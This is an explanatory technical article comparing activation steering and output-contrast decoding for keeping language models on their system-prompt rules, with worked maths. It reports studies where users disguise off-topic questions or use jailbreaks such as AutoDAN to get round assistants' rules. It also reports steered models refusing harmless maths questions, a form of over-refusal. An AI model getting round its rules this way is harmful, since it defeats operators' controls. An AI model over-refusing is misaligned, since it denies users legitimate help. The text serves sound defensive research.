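# Steering language models by contrasting activations or contrasting outputs

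## Two ways to use the difference between two prompts

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, one small piece at a time. Developers building products on such a model usually control it by writing instructions. When instructions aren't enough, they can retrain the network, which requires data and computing time. A third option is to change the model's behaviour while it runs, without altering the trained network.

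*Activation steering* and *output contrast* both start with a pair of prompts, one calling for the behaviour the developer wants and the other for its opposite. The model processes both prompts, and the developer takes the difference between the results, scales it up or down, and adds it back. In activation steering, the developer takes the difference between the network's internal states and adds it inside the network. In output contrast, the developer takes the difference between the scores the network gives to possible next words and adds it just before the model selects a word.

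### From a prompt to a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a token's vector, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and adds the result to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran many of their experiments on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model whose residual stream contains 1,600 numbers for each token.

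After the last layer, the model converts the final vector of the last token into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Only the gaps between logits matter: a token whose logit lies one point above another's is $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as probable. The software samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. A change in a single early token can therefore redirect the whole answer.

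A system prompt consists of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. In the usual design, the model processes these instructions as tokens in the same input as the conversation, and gives them special weight only to the extent that it was trained to.

### A medical assistant that should stay on topic

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) created 21 assistants in *OffTopicEval* by writing system prompts. The prompt for one of them, CareCompanion, tells the model to help patients prepare for medical visits, manage their medicines safely and follow up afterwards. It also forbids diagnoses, politics and hacking advice, warns the model about users who ask it to ignore its rules, and supplies a fixed apology for anything out of scope.

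Across the 21 assistants, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, accepted 99.5% of the permitted questions but refused only 25.5% of the off-topic ones. When Lei and colleagues disguised the off-topic questions as tasks within the assistant's remit, refusals fell to 1.6%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial flagships of the time, refused over 95% of both the plain and the disguised off-topic questions. Results were still uneven in *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), which tested 32 model configurations with users who tried to get round the system prompt's rules on topics, format, disclosure or tool use. On average, the models followed the rules 84.6% of the time.

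Part of the trouble probably comes from training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) open *Steer Model beyond Assistant* with a medical assistant of this kind, which explains quantum mechanics despite an instruction to refuse. They attribute the failure to the last stage of training, which rewards a model for being knowledgeable and accommodating. An instruction to withhold help conflicts with that training.

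*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as a demand for structured data and a demand for plain prose. Each model obeyed at least 94% of the time when given only one instruction. When the system prompt and the user's message contained opposite instructions, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 10% of cases. Yet a simple classifier could predict from the residual stream, before the answer began, which instruction the model would follow. Its balanced accuracy was 97%, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the style of wording. The activations therefore contain a usable signal about the conflict even when the model doesn't follow the system prompt, which is a good reason to try intervening on them. Adding a direction built from such classifiers to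 the activations raised compliance from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. All four concerned format or style, so the result may not carry over to refusing a question.

Long conversations may weaken the system prompt further. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that adherence to the prompt fades, in one study within eight rounds. This may happen because the prompt makes up a shrinking share of what the model reads. *Drift No More?* (2025), however, reports that the drift levels off and that simple reminders reduce it.

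When Lei and colleagues appended a sentence to the user's question telling the model to go back to the system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, while it still accepted 98.3% of permitted ones. But the same sentence reduced Gemma-3-27B's acceptance of permitted questions from 73.7% to 37.1%. Better prompting is the obvious first thing to try, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that it outperforms activation steering overall, so any more elaborate method should be tested against a carefully written prompt.

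Still, a prompt has no strength setting, so if it fails, the developer can only reword it and try again. A prompt can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023), telling OPT-6.7B, a model not trained to follow instructions, to avoid toxic text raised its average toxicity score from 0.152 to 0.200.

### What goes into a contrast pair

A contrast pair is two prompts, or two sets of prompts, that differ in the behaviour the developer wants to control and in as little else as possible. For the medical assistant, the positive side is the CareCompanion system prompt followed by a user's question. The negative side keeps the question but replaces the system prompt, for example with the stock line "You are a helpful assistant". Dong and colleagues also tried a description of an over-helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. Lei and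 colleagues inverted the policy, telling the model to reject permitted questions and accept forbidden ones.

The choice of negative prompt matters because the difference contains everything that separates the two prompts. When the negative prompt is the stock line, the difference presumably includes medical vocabulary and a general readiness to refuse, as well as the wanted rule about topics. Dong and colleagues' results with output contrast fit that reading. With the stock line as the negative prompt and a strength of 1, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of plain off-topic questions rose from 18% to 61%, but its acceptance of permitted questions fell from 99% to 73%. With the over-helpful description, refusals rose only to 44%, but acceptance fell only to 98%. The effect of the more specific pair varied between models. With it, Qwen-2.5-7B accepted more permitted questions but refused fewer off-topic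 ones.

### Where each method acts

Activation steering adds the average activation difference between the two sides of the contrast pairs to the activations at a chosen layer while the model generates:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the current activation, $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the model's activations on the positive and negative sides of pair $i$, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is its strength.

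Output contrast runs the model under both prompts at every step and amplifies the difference between their logits:

$$z = z^{+} + \alpha\left(z^{+} - z^{-}\right)$$

Softmax then turns $z$ into probabilities as usual. On the path from prompt to token, the two interventions sit here:

> prompt → tokens → activations, layer by layer (*activation steering adds* $\alpha v$) → logits (*output contrast adds* $\alpha(z^{+}-z^{-})$) → softmax → sampled token

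The second formula can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a user asks CareCompanion about quantum mechanics, and the reply can open with only two tokens, "I", which begins the apology, or "Quantum", which begins an answer. Under the positive prompt their logits are 2 and 3, so the apology has a 27% chance. Under the negative prompt they are 0.5 and 3.5. The system prompt therefore raises the logit of "I" by 1.5 and lowers that of "Quantum" by 0.5, but an answer is still more likely than an apology. A strength of 1 applies these changes a second time, which makes the logits 3.5 and 2.5 and raises the chance of an apology to 73%.

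Activation steering aims at the same result but intervenes earlier in the model. It shifts a vector that the later layers still have to process before producing the logits, so the same simple arithmetic can't predict the outcome. The values of $\alpha$ in the two methods also aren't comparable, because $\alpha$ multiplies a vector in the residual stream in activation steering and a difference in scores in the output method.

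### Where the methods came from

Earlier forms of output contrast needed extra models. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes two from 2021, GeDi and DExperts. GeDi trains a separate language model to estimate whether a partial text fits a desired label. DExperts fine-tunes an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model and adds the difference between their scores to the main model's scores. In 2022 Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding, which compares the outputs of a strong model and a weak one to suppress generic text.

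Comparing two prompts in a single model removed the need for a second model. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that others had already compared logits from two prompts; their method, PREADD, added a freely adjustable strength. To reduce toxicity, PREADD runs the model with and without a prefix that *encourages* toxic text, and pushes the scores away from the prefixed version. In the same year, *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied a technique from image generation to language models. Image researchers had first used a separate classifier to make a picture match its caption, then replaced it by comparing the generator's own predictions with and without the caption. An image model needs special training for this, but a language model can simply run without its prompt. The paper's formula starts from the unprompted scores and adds the difference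 between the prompted and unprompted scores, multiplied by a guidance weight $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ equals $1+\alpha$ in the notation above.

Sanchez and colleagues also replaced the empty prompt with a chatbot's default system prompt, which gives a contrast pair of the CareCompanion type. In a blind comparison at a guidance weight of 3, human judges preferred the guided answers 75% of the time when judging how well they followed the system prompt. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) also reports significant gains from guidance with negative examples. *PromptCD* (2026) pairs prompts that explicitly encourage a behavior with prompts that explicitly discourage it.

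Activation steering also has precedents in image generation, where researchers in 2016 were shifting a generator's internal variables along a direction for smiling. By 2022 others had found steering vectors for language models, but each vector required its own optimisation run. Turner and colleagues' method, Activation Addition, replaces the optimisation with a subtraction. For example, it takes the activations for "Love", subtracts those for "Hate", and adds the scaled result while the model processes another prompt. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. Adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that contained wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

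Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that a single pair of prompts did not work consistently across behaviours. They averaged over hundreds of pairs to cancel the noise. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question and changes only the answer letter at the end. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) still uses the standard method of averaging over matched prompts, though its pairs take a different form.

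### Who can use them

Activation steering involves reading the activations at a chosen layer and writing new values back. Panickssery and colleagues did this by modifying the model's code, which requires having the model on one's own machine. Output contrast needs only the full logits under both prompts at every step and control over which token comes next. It doesn't read or change activations, so it doesn't depend on the network's architecture, which Sanchez and colleagues consider an advantage.

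The difference in who can use the two methods is smaller than it sounds. Dong and colleagues present output contrast as the more accessible method, but they tested it only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they needed the logits. Pei and colleagues said in 2023 that their method would run through OpenAI's GPT-3 interface, but inefficiently. A customer who receives only finished text can use neither method. Companies that serve their own models and anyone working with open weights can use both. An operator whose software exposes logits but hides activations can use only output contrast.

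### What a fair comparison has to measure

Reliability is how consistently the behaviour changes in the intended direction across different inputs. For CareCompanion, this covers both accepting permitted questions and refusing the rest. Lei and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the acceptance and refusal rates, which is low whenever either rate is low, so an assistant that refuses everything scores zero.

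Fluency needs a separate check, because a broken answer can pass an automatic test of behaviour. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering runs, the model appeared to obey the system prompt 27.6% of the time, about double its usual rate, even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

The two methods use extra compute at different times. Dong and colleagues put the compute for output contrast at roughly double that of ordinary generation. Activation steering only adds a vector during generation, but finding the right layer and strength requires a search beforehand. Lei and colleagues tried 13 strengths across the middle half of each network.

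A model that behaves well on ordinary prompts can still fail on adversarial ones, which are designed to defeat the control. Qwen-3-235B refused 99.3% of Lei and colleagues' plain off-topic questions but only 28.7% of the disguised ones. One successful attack can also make the model less likely to refuse later questions. After Llama-3.3-70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate on plain off-topic questions dropped from 99.6% to 53.0%.

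## Steering with a difference between activations

The formula for activation steering fits on one line. Most of the work is writing the contrast pairs, deciding which activations to record, and finding an effective layer and strength. Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced, shows the usual order of these steps.

### From contrast pairs to a steered answer

The developer first writes the pairs. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 multiple-choice questions for each behaviour and kept another 50 for testing. For refusal, GPT-4 wrote questions such as how to plagiarise an essay without detection, each with one option that gives a tip and one that declines. A CareCompanion version could ask about quantum mechanics, with an explanation as option A and the fixed apology as option B. The positive copy of the question would end with "B" and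 the negative copy with "A".

The model then reads both copies while the software records the residual stream at the answer letter. The letter comes after the question and both options, and it seems to commit the model to a behaviour. When Llama 2 7B Chat continued writing after one of these letters, it typically justified that option, even when it would normally have disagreed.

The average difference over all pairs is the steering vector for that layer. Part of each difference reflects only that "A" and "B" are different tokens. This part cancels in the average if "B" marks the wanted answer in half of the pairs, but remains if "B" always does. Panickssery and colleagues checked their data with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The activations always split into two groups by letter. In useful data they also split by behaviour, and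 for refusal this second split appeared suddenly at layer 10.

To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at each layer in turn, with strengths of 1 and −1, and measured how much the answers to the 50 held-out questions shifted. Layer 13 worked best in the 7B model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13B model. After choosing the layer, they varied the strength, keeping to values that left the text readable.

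This search has two weaknesses. Residual-stream vectors grow roughly exponentially in length from layer to layer, so a strength that suits one layer may be wrong for another, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose the layer using the same 50 questions that they used to report the effect, which probably makes the effect look slightly larger than it is. *AutoLexSteer* avoids the second problem by reserving 10% of its test prompts for choosing the settings. It tries every layer with strengths from 0.5 to 5 and selects one combination per model: layer 11 and strength 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 8 and strength 1.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

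The search also needs a rule for weighing the behaviour against text quality. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, chose the setting that produced the strongest behaviour while keeping at least 90% of the coherence score of the unsteered, well-prompted model. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, this rule gave layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion.

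Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, also settled on layer 29 for a 70B Llama model, and on layer 15 of 32 for an 8B one. Good layers therefore tend to be between a quarter and a half of the way through the network. A plausible reason, suggested by Panickssery and colleagues, is that activations begin to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through, and the model may already have used the relevant information by the later layers. In their 7B model, a vector added after about layer 17 had much less effect.

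Steering strengths transfer between models less well than relative layer depths do. In Hao and colleagues' tests, the desired behaviour increased with strength up to about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model, then declined. At strengths above 10, the models produced gibberish.

During generation, the software adds $\alpha v$ to the chosen layer's activations for every token after the user's prompt. The shifted activations also affect later tokens through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information across tokens. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might give the same effect with less damage to the text, but they leave that to future work.

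### One pair or hundreds

Activation Addition, an earlier method by Turner and colleagues, follows the same steps with a single pair of prompts. The software pads the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and subtracts the activations position by position. This gives a short sequence of vectors, one per position. The software multiplies them by the strength and adds them to the activations at the first positions of the user's prompt.

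Activation Addition adds its vectors only at positions in the prompt, so they affect the generated text only through attention to those positions. Turner and colleagues found that adding the vectors later in the prompt steered more strongly, but that changing the last position reliably broke the syntax. Contrastive Activation Addition changes the last position at every step and still produces readable text at moderate strengths, perhaps because its additions are smaller. In Activation Addition, an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked at a strength of 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to.

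| | Activation Addition | Contrastive Activation Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs | One, such as "Love" and "Hate" | 290 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions |
| Activations recorded at | Every position of both prompts | The answer letter |
| Result | One vector for each position | One vector |
| Added to | The opening positions of the user's prompt | Every position after the prompt |
| Strengths in the published examples | Mostly 1 to 15 | 1 or 2 |

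With only one pair of prompts, the choice of negative prompt matters a lot. "Love" minus blank space, at a strength of 3, left the continuation of "I hate you because" as hostile as before, whereas "Love" minus "Hate" reversed its tone. But "weddings" minus blank space worked well. Turner and colleagues say the negative prompt implicitly specifies the direction. A topic may need less specification than a feeling. The best layer also varied with the concept, from layer 6 for love to layer 23 for a vector about conspiracies.

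Turner and colleagues tested whether this method amounts to adding an extra word to the prompt. They took the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" before any layer had processed the words, and added it at layer 20. The text became barely angrier, so most of the effect must come from what the first 20 layers compute. *AutoLexSteer* reports a similar result for vectors that push a model from one word towards another. On a scale from 0 to 2, vectors built from unprocessed words scored 0.43 and vectors built from mid-network activations scored 1.28.

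Hao and colleagues built vectors from as few as one and as many as several hundred examples, and saw little improvement beyond 80 to 100. They also tried a single pair of general descriptions, one urging the model to maximise its control over decisions and the other urging it to defer to humans. On multiple-choice questions, this pair steered the 8B model poorly and the 70B model somewhat better. The comparison is weaker evidence about the number of pairs than it seems, because the single pair also differed in format from the larger set, which consisted of multiple-choice questions.

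### A worked example with two numbers

An activation in a real model has thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the first coordinate measures CareCompanion's readiness to decline a question, and the second measures something irrelevant, such as the length of the text so far. Three contrast pairs give these differences:

$$(2,-1), \quad (4,-1), \quad (0,-1)$$

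Their average is the steering vector:

$$v = \frac{(2,-1)+(4,-1)+(0,-1)}{3} = (2,-1)$$

With a strength of 1.5, an activation of $(0.5, 2)$ becomes

$$(0.5, 2) + 1.5 \times (2,-1) = (3.5, 0.5)$$

Readiness to decline rises by 3, as intended. The irrelevant coordinate falls by 1.5, which nobody wanted.

For the pair with the difference $(0,-1)$, switching from the negative to the positive side didn't change the model's readiness to decline. But if a user later asks the same question, the software still adds the full $(3,-1.5)$. The average doesn't show that the difference varies from pair to pair, which may be one reason why a vector that works on average fails on some inputs.

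### How to keep other differences out of the vector

Averaging removes differences that vary at random between pairs, but it can't remove a difference that points the same way in every pair, like the −1 in the example, however many pairs the developer collects. *AutoLexSteer* lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the way the task is framed as common sources of such differences. If every positive text is shorter than its partner, the vector also pushes towards whatever the model associates with short texts.

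The CareCompanion prompt paired with the stock line has this problem. A cleaner pair would use the same system prompt on both sides and change only the closing instruction, which would tell the model either to decline anything outside its role or to answer whatever the user asks. Herbster and colleagues built their honesty pairs this way. Each prompt gives the model a role and a specific past failure, such as overlooking a security hole in a code review, then tells it either to report the failure truthfully or to deflect. The model writes its own answer to each version, so neither answer is in another author's style. Fifty such scenarios were enough to build the vector.

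Using the same instructions on both sides of the contrast also helps. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 pairs of reply openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", to make 10,000 pairs. Each instruction appears equally often on both sides, so its topic cancels out of the difference. They averaged the activations only over the tokens of the reply opening. They warn that for long prompts, averaging over all tokens could introduce a bias from length, and that the last token may be more informative.

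*AutoLexSteer* automates the cleaning. Its pairs are lists of clues for a guessing game: "money, finance, teller, account" points to a bank, and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" to a treasury. A language model writes 500 pairs for each contrast, and four filters reduce them to about 130:

- A word-level check drops pairs that contain the answer or a near-synonym, use vague filler words, or differ in length by more than two tokens.
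- A second call to a language model checks that the clues fit the intended words and that the two lists are balanced.
- A simple classifier tries to tell the positive from the negative lists by their activations. The pipeline drops pairs that it can't separate well enough.
- The last filter merges near-duplicates, which would otherwise make the sample look larger than it is.

The other filters are still needed alongside the classifier test, because a classifier could separate two sets of prompts perfectly by their length. A high score shows only that the activations differ in some consistent way. If length were held equal in the worked example, the three differences would be $(2,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,0)$. The vector would be $(2,0)$, and the activation $(0.5,2)$ would move to $(3.5,2)$. Cleaner pairs would remove the side effect, but the question with no measured difference would still receive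 the full shift.

### Switching the vector on and off

A vector that makes CareCompanion decline questions about physics will also push it to decline questions about medicines. Gated steering addresses this by checking the current activations before changing them. Lee and colleagues call their version Conditional Activation Steering, or CAST. It uses a behaviour vector $v$ to induce refusal and a condition vector $c$ to detect the kind of prompt that should be refused.

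They extract both with PCA instead of a simple average. They subtract the overall mean from the activations of both sides, then take the direction along which the activations vary most. For the condition vector, the positive side consisted of 4,050 harmful requests and the negative side of randomly chosen harmless ones.

When a prompt arrives, the software takes the activation $h$ at a chosen layer, finds the part of it that lies along $c$, and computes the cosine similarity between that part and $h$. This measures how closely the two point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. The rule is

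$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \quad \text{if} \quad \cos\bigl(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h\bigr) > \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. In practice Lee and colleagues squash the projected part with a tanh function first, to make the values more predictable. Depending on the layer, the harmful prompts may lie below the threshold instead of above it, so a search over the training prompts chooses the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison together.

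For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8B model, the search selected layer 7 and values below 0.048. Without steering, the model refused 19% of harmful and 1% of harmless requests. Adding the refusal vector for every request raised these figures to 98% and 92%. With the gate, they were 83% and 2%, which removed nearly all the unwanted refusals but also some of the wanted ones.

The software makes the comparison only once, while the model first reads the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the software adds the refusal vector at every later step. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) follows the same procedure in its tests of CAST and looks for the condition only in the early layers. Checking only the prompt saves computation, but the software then can't react to a reply that goes wrong halfway through. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) points out that raising the steering strength hardly helps when the condition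 is strict, because the software doesn't steer most inputs.

A developer can measure the gate's contribution by following *PatchBench* (2026), which gives CAST the same refusal vector and strength as ordinary steering. The two methods then differ only in the gate, which *PatchBench* selects on validation prompts.

CAST suits an assistant like CareCompanion because a developer can build a condition vector for health questions and add the refusal vector whenever a prompt does *not* match it. The developer then doesn't have to list everything the assistant should refuse. Lee and colleagues found that such a restriction extended to categories absent from the training prompts, such as gambling and malware. It worked better for topics that are far from the others in meaning. CareCompanion's ban on diagnoses would therefore be hard to enforce this way, since a request for a diagnosis is still a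 health question and would probably match the condition vector.

Contaminated pairs can spoil a condition vector as well as a behaviour vector. When *AlphaSteer* (2025) applied CAST's procedure to Llama-3.1-8B, most mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the steered model refused them and scored 0% on two standard mathematics tests. The harmful prompts and the randomly drawn harmless ones differ in much more than harm, so the condition vector presumably picked up something else that mathematics problems share with the harmful set. Lee and colleagues used more closely matched pairs for their topic conditions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the same 1,300 instructions for each topic, keeping the first word, the sentence structure and the approximate length.

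### Letting the prompt set the strength

A switch that turns steering on or off applies the same strength to every prompt it steers. Some prompts need stronger steering than others, especially jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes the strength from each prompt's activations.

They start from three small groups of prompts: harmful ones that the model refuses, harmful ones that it answers, and harmless ones that it answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, each group had 15 examples. They record the activation at the last token of each prompt and average it within each group. The mean for refused harmful prompts minus the mean for answered harmful prompts gives a rejection direction, $d_r$. The mean for answered harmless prompts minus the mean for answered harmful prompts gives a second direction, $d_c$, which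 separates harmless from harmful prompts when the model answers both.

For a new prompt with activation $h$, the software measures its position along each direction, starting from the mean $\mu$ of the answered harmful prompts. It then converts each position into a strength:

$$p_r = (h-\mu)\cdot d_r, \qquad \alpha_r = w_r\,p_r + b_r$$

$$p_c = (h-\mu)\cdot d_c, \qquad \alpha_c = w_c\,p_c + b_c$$

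To find $w_r$ and $b_r$, Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model answered, recorded how strong a push each one needed before the model refused, and fitted a line to the results. They fitted $w_c$ and $b_c$ in the same way to harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused. A search on separate validation prompts refined both lines, and fixed limits keep the strengths from growing until the text breaks down. The final step adds both pushes at every token and layer:

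$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha_r v_r + \alpha_c v_c$$

Here $v_r$ is the rejection direction. The compliance vector $v_c$ is the part of $d_c$ that lies along the rejection direction, with its sign reversed if it doesn't make the model more compliant. At any one layer, both vectors lie on the same line and can offset each other. The second direction, $d_c$, adds information about the prompt, but steering still moves the activation only along the rejection direction.

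The averages for Llama-3.1-8B show why the method needs both measurements. Prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its wording automatically, lay at −75 on the rejection direction and received a rejection strength of 0.22. Ordinary requests lay at −51 and received 0.09, so on this direction alone they look like milder attacks. The other direction separated the two groups. AutoDAN prompts lay at −17 and received a compliance strength of 0.03, while ordinary requests lay at 6 and received 0.22. When Zhao and colleagues removed the compliance vector, the model fully answered 74% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, down from 98%.

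The fitted lines work only to the extent that new prompts resemble the ones used to fit them. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of seven families of jailbreaks and found that they lay in different regions, some of which overlapped with the activations of harmless prompts.

### Deciding token by token

Herbster and colleagues assess each token of the reply separately, whereas CAST and AdaSteer assess the prompt and then treat every token of the reply alike. They train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to distinguish activations from honest and dishonest answers. The classifier's weights give the steering direction, which turned out to be close to the difference between the two classes' average activations. The classifier's decision boundary, where both classes are equally likely, gives the threshold.

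For each token, the software measures how far the activation lies along the steering direction. If this value is above the threshold, the token already looks honest and the software leaves it unchanged. If the value is below the threshold, one version of the method, *Steer-to-Target-Projection*, moves it to a fixed target, the average value for the honest examples plus $\alpha$ standard deviations. The other version, *Steer-to-Mirror-Projection*, moves the value in proportion to its distance from the threshold. At a strength of 1, the value ends up as far above the threshold as it was below.

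In the worked example, a convenient measure of position is $s = (h\cdot v)/(v\cdot v)$, which counts how many lengths of $v$ the activation extends along the steering direction. Suppose that the threshold is 0.4, and that the positive examples have an average position of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With $\alpha = 1$ the target is then 1.2. Three tokens fare as follows:

| Activation | Position $s$ | Ungated, $\alpha=1.5$ | Moved to target | Mirrored, $\alpha=1$ |
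|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | −0.2 | (3.5, 0.5) | (3.3, 0.6) | (2.9, 0.8) |
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | (4, −0.5) | (3, 0) | (1.8, 0.6) |
| (3, 1) | 1.0 | (6, −0.5) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

Ungated steering pushes the token at $(3,1)$ to $(6,-0.5)$, although it was already well on the wanted side. CAST would do the same once a prompt had opened its gate. Both token-level methods leave this token in place. They differ most on the token at $(1,1)$, just below the threshold. The target method moves it by the full length of $v$, more than twice as far as the mirror method does.

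Herbster and colleagues fit the classifier to activations averaged over whole answers but apply the threshold to single tokens, which vary more. They checked that the honest and dishonest sides remain separate for single tokens. The threshold still depends on clean pairs. A fourth token at $(1,-2)$ has the same readiness to decline as the token at $(1,1)$, but the irrelevant second coordinate moves its position to 0.8, so the gate does not change it. With the clean vector $(2,0)$, both tokens would have a position of 0.5, and the gate would treat them alike.

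## Steering with a difference between outputs

Output contrast needs two prompts and a strength. The user doesn't have to choose a layer or prepare a vector, because the software computes a new difference for every token of the reply. This requires running the model twice at each step.

### One decoding step

Suppose that a user has asked CareCompanion about quantum mechanics and the model has written the first few tokens of its reply. The software chooses the next token as follows:

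1. It builds two inputs. One contains the positive prompt, the user's question and the reply so far. The other contains the negative prompt and the same question and reply.
2. It runs the model on both inputs, which gives two sets of logits for the next token, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$.
3. It subtracts $z^{-}$ from $z^{+}$, multiplies the difference by the strength $\alpha$, and adds the result to $z^{+}$.
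4. It rules out every token to which the model gives too little probability under the positive prompt. This is the plausibility cut-off, which some versions omit.
5. It applies softmax to the remaining scores and samples a token, or simply takes the token with the highest score.
6. It appends that token to both inputs and returns to step 2.

*ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives this loop as pseudocode, without the cut-off. The code appends each new token to both inputs, so the model never writes a whole answer under the negative prompt. It only scores possible next tokens for the shared reply. If each input had its own reply, the logits would soon differ because of the replies as well as the prompts.

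The difference is added to $z^{+}$, which already includes the effect of the positive prompt, because a prompt often moves the logits in the right direction but not far enough. *PromptCD* gives examples from a 7B Llama 2 model in which the prompt contradicts a fact from training. One prompt states that the official language of France is English and asks for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country. The prompt raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6, which left "French" ahead by 0.5.

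Without the prompt, "French" had led by 7.1, so the prompt had narrowed the gap by 6.5 points. Contrasting the two runs adds that change again, multiplied by the strength $\alpha$, so a strength of only 0.08 would put "English" ahead. By the same calculation, another failure would need a strength of 0.5, and a third, where the prompt had barely changed the scores, would need 1.8. A strength that is just enough for one question can be far too weak for another.

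### One formula in several notations

The formula for output contrast has two equivalent forms:

$$z = z^{+} + \alpha\left(z^{+} - z^{-}\right) = (1+\alpha)\,z^{+} - \alpha\,z^{-}$$

Written with the guidance weight $\gamma = 1+\alpha$ of classifier-free guidance, the same formula is:

$$z = z^{-} + \gamma\left(z^{+} - z^{-}\right) = \gamma\,z^{+} + (1-\gamma)\,z^{-}$$

A guidance weight of 1 is ordinary prompting, and a weight of 0 leaves only the negative prompt. Weights between 0 and 1 weaken the prompt's influence. *DIAL* (2026), which trains a small add-on to imitate guidance, uses weights from 0.5 to 2 ($\alpha$ from −0.5 to 1) because the guided text becomes less coherent above that range.

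Some papers combine log-probabilities instead of logits. This gives the same result, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores such constants. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

$$p_i \;\propto\; p_i^{+}\left(\frac{p_i^{+}}{p_i^{-}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The method multiplies each token's usual probability by a power of the ratio between its probabilities under the two prompts. Common words such as "and" tend to have similar probabilities under both, so their scores change little. Pei and colleagues say this is why a developer can raise the strength without immediately ruining the text.

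### PREADD, ROSE and Self-CD

PREADD, from Pei and colleagues, compares the model's outputs for a prompt with and without an added prefix. ROSE, from Zhong and colleagues, compares a safety-minded system prompt with a deliberately unsafe "reverse" prompt, and pushes the model away from the unsafe one. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Self-CD, which aims to stop models from refusing harmless questions because of a single word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. Self-CD compares the model with and without a system prompt that emphasises safety, and pushes it away from the safety prompt.

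Each paper defines its strength differently. The table calls the published strength $a$ and converts it to $\alpha$:

| Method | Published rule | Positive side | Typical $a$ | Equivalent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | $z^{-}+a(z^{+}-z^{-})$ | With the prompt | 1.5 | $a-1=0.5$ |
| PREADD, wanted prefix | $z^{-}+a(z^{+}-z^{-})$ | With the prefix | 2 | $a-1=1$ |
| PREADD, unwanted prefix | $z^{+}+a(z^{-}-z^{+})$ | Without the prefix | −1 | $-a=1$ |
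| ROSE | $z^{+}-a\,z^{-}$ | Safety-minded prompt | 0.5 | $a/(1-a)=1$ |
| Self-CD | $z^{-}-a(z^{-}-z^{+})$ | Without the safety prompt | 2.5 | $a-1=1.5$ |

The published values run from −1 to 2.5, but the equivalent strengths all lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Dong and colleagues similarly recommend starting between 0.5 and 1. They found that behaviours at odds with the model's training, such as refusing to help or pretending to be bad at mathematics, needed strengths between 1 and 2.

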